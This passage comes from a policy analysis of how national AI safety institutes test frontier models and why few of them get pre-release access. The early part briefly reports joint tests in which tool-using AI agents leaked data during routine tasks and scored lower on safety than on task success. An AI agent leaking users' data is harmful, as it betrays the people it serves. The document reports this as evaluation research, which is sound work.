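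Members have also worked in pairs. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* describes a 2026 exercise in which Singapore and South Korea used 12 realistic tasks to test whether agents leak data during routine work such as customer service. The two countries shared the scenarios but ran their own tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in South Korea's runs of two scenarios, the agents got 81.4% to 100% of the work right but had average safety scores of 60.8% to 88.9%. In one scenario that Singapore ran, two models did all the work correctly but never did it fully safely. Britain and the United States also worked as a pair when they tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after its developer had launched it.

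| Exercise | Models | Stage when tested | Members that ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Open-weight | Singapore; Japan and Australia for one language each |
| Agents, fraud and leaks, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight, both unnamed | No sign that the closed model was unreleased | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
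| Agents, cyber, July 2025 | Two open models, unnamed | Already public | Britain, the EU AI Office, Australia |
| Data leaks, 2026 | Models acting as office and customer-service agents | No sign of pre-release access | Singapore and South Korea |

So far as the public record goes, the network has never given an institute pre-release access that it didn't already have. The only possible exception among the network's own tests is the closed model in the third exercise. South Korea's institute ran it separately at 11 different settings, which it could have done as an ordinary customer, and no member has described the model as unreleased. The joint tests of unreleased models in 2024 involved only the American and British institutes, which had their own agreements with the developers.

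The network's defenders could fairly reply that these exercises were meant to improve methods, and did. The three institutes aren't ready to share an unreleased model while they can't agree on a score for school mathematics.

### What prevents institutes from sharing results

A developer that gives UK AISI a list of known weaknesses in its safeguards has agreed to tell one government, and outsiders don't know whether the agreement lets the institute pass on even a summary. A developer would also have to consider who else works with each member. For the language tests, Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including a university institute and a security firm, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Involving that many organisations is harmless when anyone can download the model, but a developer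 might object if the model were unreleased.

Classified findings are even harder to share. The United States has exchanged intelligence with Australia, Britain and Canada for decades, but has no comparable arrangement with Kenya. A finding about nuclear weapons might therefore reach only some members of the network.

Canada's institute has published a case for maximum transparency in testing, which UK AISI summarises. Even this case would let testers withhold the most sensitive material: their questions on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and details of successful jailbreaks. These are also the main subjects of pre-release testing.

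The members' different roles also make joint testing difficult. If UK AISI told the network about a fault in an unreleased Claude model, the EU AI Office, which can fine Anthropic, would hear about it, and Anthropic might then tell UK AISI less. CAISI's remit includes opposing foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome, so it has little reason to help a regulator build a case against an American company.

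American involvement has also varied. The American institute helped lead the pilot, only commented on the cyber analysis in the second exercise, and took no part in the third. It stayed in the network, however, and hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026, members published the points they agreed on about automated testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* said the purpose was to build trust and confident adoption. Governments with these different aims can still agree on how to run a benchmark, but sharing models is harder. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers for a time,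 and it is unlikely to have welcomed Britain passing its findings to eight other members.

### Proposals for wider access

The easiest remedy is for an institute with access to write a summary for those without it. The summary could follow the Canadian proposal, under which testers would explain their purpose and method clearly but withhold dangerous details. For example, the institute could tell Kenya that a new model writes convincing phishing messages in Kiswahili, but not share the prompt that produced them.

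The developer would still have to agree, and summaries can introduce mistakes. In the 2025 cyber tests, the institutes varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and made little difference to Model F's. UK AISI's summary of the same exercise reverses the two models. The discrepancy mattered little, and readers who noticed it could check the full report. A ministry that had only a confidential summary of tests on an unreleased model would have nothing to check it against.

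Visiting testers would avoid part of this problem. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on cooperation between the EU AI Office and UK AISI, lists staff exchanges as an option, along with the alternative of letting the two compete for talent. If UK AISI hosted a Japanese tester for a month, that person could test a new model in Japanese without the developer having to deal with another institute. But the developer would have to accept the visitor, who might also need security clearance. An American order like the one in June 2026 would require a licence for the visitor as well as for the British hosts. A visitor from the AI Office would also worry a developer much more than one from Japan.

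Adan and colleagues propose a larger change, in which every participant in a joint exercise would have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to analyse and publish its results. They also ask developers for renewable access lasting several years. They base their case on how work was divided in the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent tests, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. Canada has no recorded model runs in any exercise either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the division. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

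Pooling appeals to developers mainly because they would deal with fewer testers, and this proposal conflicts with that. Access for all ten members would bring back the five hours of calls a day and the extra risk of leaks. Giving access to one lead institute per region would be a compromise, but neighbouring institutes would then depend on the lead, much as Kenya now depends on Singapore. A regional lead may also know less about its region than it appears to. Kenya's institute is the only African member, and its skill in Kiswahili is little help in judging an answer in Yoruba.

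Under mutual recognition, governments would accept one another's test results, so a developer could put a model through one set of tests instead of several. The network's guidance could prepare for this, since UK AISI expects common methods to make results easier to compare. The institutes would have much to settle first. In the pilot's reading test, a model scored 82.7 with one institute and 73.3 with another, a difference that could mean passing in one country and failing in another. The AI Office would also remain responsible for enforcing European law, whatever a British report concluded.

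Any scheme that relies on a few institutes also makes everyone else depend on their access. During the September interruption, governments relying on British results for a new American model would have had to wait too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI can still act as an "honest broker" in technical fields because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. Their argument is more convincing for the research they recommend, on identifying and tracing the actions of AI agents, than for unreleased American models, which UK AISI can share only if it has access to them.

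Institutes can share their tools without any of these permissions. The AI Security Institute has published a playbook, with much of the code, for organisations that want to build their own testing platform. France's institute advises testers with little money to first settle which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and to run quick tests before expensive ones. A new institute could start testing open-weight models this way within months. It would then be better prepared if a developer offered it an unreleased model.

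### What excluded countries lose

Governments outside the network can read its published reports and use its free tools, but they have no part in deciding what to test. Members tested agents in Hindi and Telugu although no Indian institute was among them, and the AI markers were least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili. Other members supplied speakers of the languages, but an Indian institute would have been better able to judge which frauds are common in India and whether the test tasks resembled them.

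Excluded countries also get their evidence late. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found none with documented access to a model before release. One project, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages, far more than the network has tested. But its researchers could warn a developer about dangerous advice in Yoruba only after people had begun to use the model.

Several of these projects also relied on free credits from technology companies, and those credits expire. The team behind Uhura, a set of tests in six African languages, used OpenAI credits to test OpenAI's models, and some of the team worked for the company. More money would help, but some useful work costs little. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips for a study of speech recognition in African languages. Access to unreleased American models is a separate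 problem. Kenya belongs to the network, and two of the 12 projects were its contributions to the network's exercises, but membership has not given it that access.

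## Which cases tell the explanations apart

Most of the explanations predict that Britain's institute will see new American models early. It is skilled, it can't fine anyone, it belongs to a close ally of the United States, and for most of its existence no American official is known to have objected to its access. Its usual access therefore does little to show which of these factors matters. The more useful cases are the few in which one factor changed, or differed between two institutes, while the others stayed nearly the same.

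### Whether skill is enough

UK AISI lost early access to new American models for some weeks and then regained it, although it had much the same staff and tools in September 2026 as in July. Its testers' skill was evidently not enough to keep that access. This is about as clean a comparison as the subject offers, because it compares an institute with itself a few weeks apart.

This case is not a perfect test, because the explanation also includes trust, and UK AISI's July tests, in which agents attacked a real software project, may have reduced trust in the institute. But a loss of trust in British testers would not explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA, which had no part in the July tests, had no access to the model either.

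Singapore is weaker evidence that skill is not enough to get access. Its institute ran most of the network's language tests in 2025 and led half of the exercise on agents, so it can clearly run a large evaluation, but it has no known early access to the leading American models. Developers may specifically want expertise in hacking and weapons, which Singapore has not shown. That is a fair reply, but the skill explanation becomes impossible to test if "skill" means whatever the British institute is good at.

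Australia's case helps test whether an institute needs technical skill to get access. Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian government, which the press reported in April 2026, provides for joint safety and security evaluations. A month later, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the country's institute as still being set up. Anthropic had therefore agreed to test models with an institute that had no track record. However, the agreement doesn't show that any testing has taken place, and the evaluations may turn out to cover only released models.

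The list of testers for the next major American release would help tell the explanations apart if it gave each institute's start date and the state of the safeguards. The text of the White House's September request would also help. If the request mentions the July tests, trust mattered more than officials have admitted.

### Whether American consent is enough

The simplest version of this explanation, that a foreign institute gets early access unless the US government objects, does not fit what happened before June 2026. No American order blocked access in that period, so other allies should have had roughly what Britain had. They had much less, and no public record shows the Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean or Canadian institute testing an unreleased American model in those years.

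This is strong evidence against consent being enough, because it involves several countries over about two years. The main weakness is that outsiders don't know which institutes asked for access. In March 2026, Japan's institute still listed in-house evaluation as something to develop, and it may never have requested an unreleased model. American officials could also have privately discouraged developers from giving access.

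A more careful version of this explanation is that an institute needs active American support, which Britain had and the others lacked. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed to share access to models, but UK AISI had reported in February that it was already testing models before deployment. The agreement therefore can't have started UK AISI's access, though it may have protected it later.

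Allies have meanwhile sought to cooperate with Britain. Australia and Britain aim to share information on emerging capabilities and how to test for them, under a memorandum of May 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) announced the renewal of a similar arrangement on 13 October, the day after Britain's minister confirmed that UK AISI would keep its access. These arrangements would make sense under any of the explanations, since a government without early access has reason to cooperate with one that has it.

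American companies can also sign international declarations that their government has not signed. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a declaration in Paris with nine governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign (Scott, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Under the declaration, developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" (Government.nl, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). A company could keep that promise without showing a model to anyone new, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration is therefore poor evidence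 that developers are free to widen access without American approval.

A list of which institutes have asked for an unreleased model since 2024, and how each developer answered, would settle most of this. If Canada asked five times and Anthropic refused each time with no official involved, American consent was not the obstacle. We could infer very little about developers from Canada's lack of access if it never asked.

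### Whether legal power attracts or repels

If legal power makes developers more willing to give access, they should have become more forthcoming with the EU around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office could begin to enforce its rules. If it makes them less willing, they should have held back or dealt with a European body that can't punish them. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 fits both predictions, because it came 39 days after the enforcement powers began and ENISA cannot impose fines.

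The timing looks like weaker evidence because, as Nieuws.nl reports, Anthropic had promised the model three months earlier, about seven weeks before the powers took effect. The American export order explains only part of the wait. It ended 33 days before 2 August, and no one has publicly explained the delay during those 33 days or the 39 days that followed.

OpenAI gave ENISA access sooner under the same law, so something other than the law must explain why the two companies differed. The reason could be their models, their relations with Washington or how much each wanted European goodwill.

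Japan and South Korea allow a second comparison. Both are rich American allies that opened institutes in 2024, but only South Korea has a law with binding safety duties for the largest models. Its agreement with Anthropic also comes closer to testing than either of Japan's agreements. This slightly favours the attraction explanation. However, South Korea's fines are tiny. Anthropic also signed with South Korea nearly eight months after Japan, and by then such agreements may have become more ambitious everywhere.

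The date of OpenAI's grant to ENISA and the letters between Anthropic and the Commission would help tell the explanations apart. A better test would be a model whose main danger was biological. Mythos was known for hacking, so ENISA was a natural recipient whether or not Anthropic wanted to avoid the regulator. A cybersecurity agency is not an obvious recipient for a model that is good at designing biological viruses. If a developer still preferred to give such a model to ENISA, or to no European body at all, that would be fairly strong evidence of repulsion.

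### Whether the home state comes first

American agencies now get some American models before any foreign tester. This could be because developers generally put their home government first, or because the US government is unusually powerful. Developers based outside the US can help show which explanation is right. If home governments generally come first, Canada's institute should see a Canadian model before UK AISI does. If developers seek the best testers, a Canadian company should go to the British or American ones.

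Cohere, in Toronto, builds language models mainly for businesses. It signed memorandums with the Canadian and British governments at the same time in June 2025. According to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, the Canadian memorandum includes research with Canada's institute on practical risks and stronger safeguards. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) provides that Cohere's work with Britain "may include exploring research collaborations" with UK AISI. In it, Cohere promises access to its latest models to research fellows on two government programmes, but not to the institute's testers.

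Neither memorandum, as published or reported, promises a test before release, so Canada's institute has no visible advantage over Britain's. The Logic's *Ottawa will look at Cohere’s tools* quotes a spokesperson for Canada's AI minister on "potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's products, but in the context of whether the government might use them. This sounds more like a customer's trial than a safety test. Cohere's chief executive was also registered to lobby Ottawa about, among other things, providing AI expertise to the institute's staff. By contrast, developers say they value Britain's institute for what its staff can teach them.

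In the United States, Cohere joined the consortium of more than 200 organisations that NIST set up around its institute, but membership did not involve handing over a model. The safety framework that Cohere (2025) published that February lists vulnerability testing by third parties and testing by customers. A government institute could be one of those third parties, but the list doesn't name one.

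Britain's memorandums with other companies suggest a reason for Cohere's more limited terms. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* refers to an existing partnership with UK AISI and a possible new programme for sharing technical information. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company agrees to deepen its work with the institute. UK AISI is the tester in all three cases, so its skill can't explain the difference. More probably, it has less reason to spend time on models that are further from the frontier. The main explanations largely leave out how dangerous a model is, but this matters to an institute with 100 technical staff, which has to choose which models to test.

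Canada's position became harder to interpret in October 2026, when the government committed to buying up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*). That is 32 times the five-year budget of Canada's institute. If the institute now gets early access, the reason may be that the government is a shareholder rather than that Cohere is Canadian. A damaging test result would also reduce the value of the government's shares. Cohere has agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company would have two home countries, and one of them, Germany, takes part in the international network only through the EU.

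France has a developer closer to the frontier. *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* (Boero, 2026) reports that Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 October. Mistral says the model has advanced cyber abilities, according to Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA* (2026), which would make it of obvious interest to a government tester. Only a test before 6 October would have been pre-release access, but a test in the following three weeks could still have mattered, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall downloaded weights.

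It remains unclear whether France's institute, CAISI or UK AISI tested Mistral Large 4 in either period. The testers named in LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) are private: Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and Orange Cyberdefense, a security company that planned to examine the model in depth after the weights came out. France is building up its evaluation capacity through a €13.5 million research programme at Inria, the national computing research institute, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Once Mistral publishes a model's weights, however, an institute's nationality no longer affects its access. When the international network tested an earlier Mistral model in ten languages, Singapore ran it in all of them.

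Japan's best-known recent AI product, Fugu, is a poor test of the explanations. Tokyo-based Sakana AI launched it in June 2026 as an alternative to Anthropic's suspended models. Fugu coordinates several existing models, and Sakana did not train a frontier model of its own (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). If Japan's institute examined Fugu before its release, it would learn something about how Fugu coordinates the models, but the models themselves might already have been on sale for months.

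LG and Naver would make a better test in South Korea, because both train their own large models. Useful evidence would be an evaluation by South Korea's institute dated before one of their launches, and a statement of whether CAISI or UK AISI had the same version. Until such evidence appears, both companies should count as unknowns, not as evidence against home priority.

Google DeepMind is hard to assign to a single home state because its headquarters are in London but its owner is American. By Google's account, UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after the model's first release. Almost every explanation predicts earlier access, since the institute was skilled, was in the same city, and had no power to fine the company, and no American order prevented sharing the model. The company's launch schedule or reluctance may have mattered more than any of these factors.

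A system card from a company such as Cohere or Mistral would answer the question if it named the government testers and said when they started. In Canada's case, the terms of the share purchase would also help if they give the government any right to test.

### How far so few cases can count

The table sets the main cases against four explanations. "Home government" includes American consent in the case of American developers.

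| Case | Skill and trust | Home government | Legal power | Theft and rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI loses and regains access, autumn 2026 | Against skill being enough; trust may have changed | Strongly for | No bearing | Weakly for: officials wanted American systems secured first |
| Other allies have no known early access before June 2026 | For | Against consent being enough | Little bearing | For: developers keep the list short |
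| Anthropic agrees to evaluations with Australia before its institute is running | Against, if they cover unreleased models | Little bearing | No bearing | Weakly against |
| ENISA receives Mythos 5, September 2026 | Little bearing | For, as a cause of part of the delay | Fits attraction and repulsion | Weakly for |
| OpenAI supplies ENISA sooner than Anthropic | Little bearing | Unclear | Cannot explain the difference | Unclear |
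| Cohere signs with Canada and Britain together | Little bearing | Weakly against home priority | No bearing | Little bearing |
| UK AISI gets Gemini 2.5 Pro after release, 2025 | Against skill being enough | Against consent being enough | No bearing | Little bearing |

The seven cases are few and not independent. Anthropic is involved in at least four of them and the British institute in three, so one company's habits or one institute's history could explain much of the pattern. Secrecy also affects which cases appear, because a test that went well may leave no public trace, while a dispute between governments reaches the newspapers.

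The explanations are hard to tell apart mainly because only two institutes are known to have regular early access, and they have much in common. Both are in English-speaking countries that have nuclear weapons, belong to a close intelligence alliance and set up their institutes early. Other countries have some of these traits but not the access. Canada and Australia share the language and the intelligence ties. France has nuclear weapons, and presumably the secret knowledge that makes a government useful for testing a model on that subject. Japan's institute opened only three months after Britain's. No single trait seems to be enough, but a combination of two or three might be, and no country yet has the mix of traits that would show which combination matters.

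A large technical team is the hardest trait to rule out, because no institute has matched UK AISI's team and still been denied pre-release access. The EU AI Office comes closest, but its power to impose large fines could also affect whether developers give it access. If Japan or Canada built a team of 100 and developers still gave it no pre-release access, that would be strong evidence against the skill explanation.

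Keeping better records would be more practical than waiting for such a case. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results and red-teaming methods. If each entry also listed the tester, the starting date and the stage of release, outsiders could check most of the comparisons above without learning anything dangerous. The declaration doesn't call for those details, and Google and the American government, two of the parties whose records would matter most, have not signed it.
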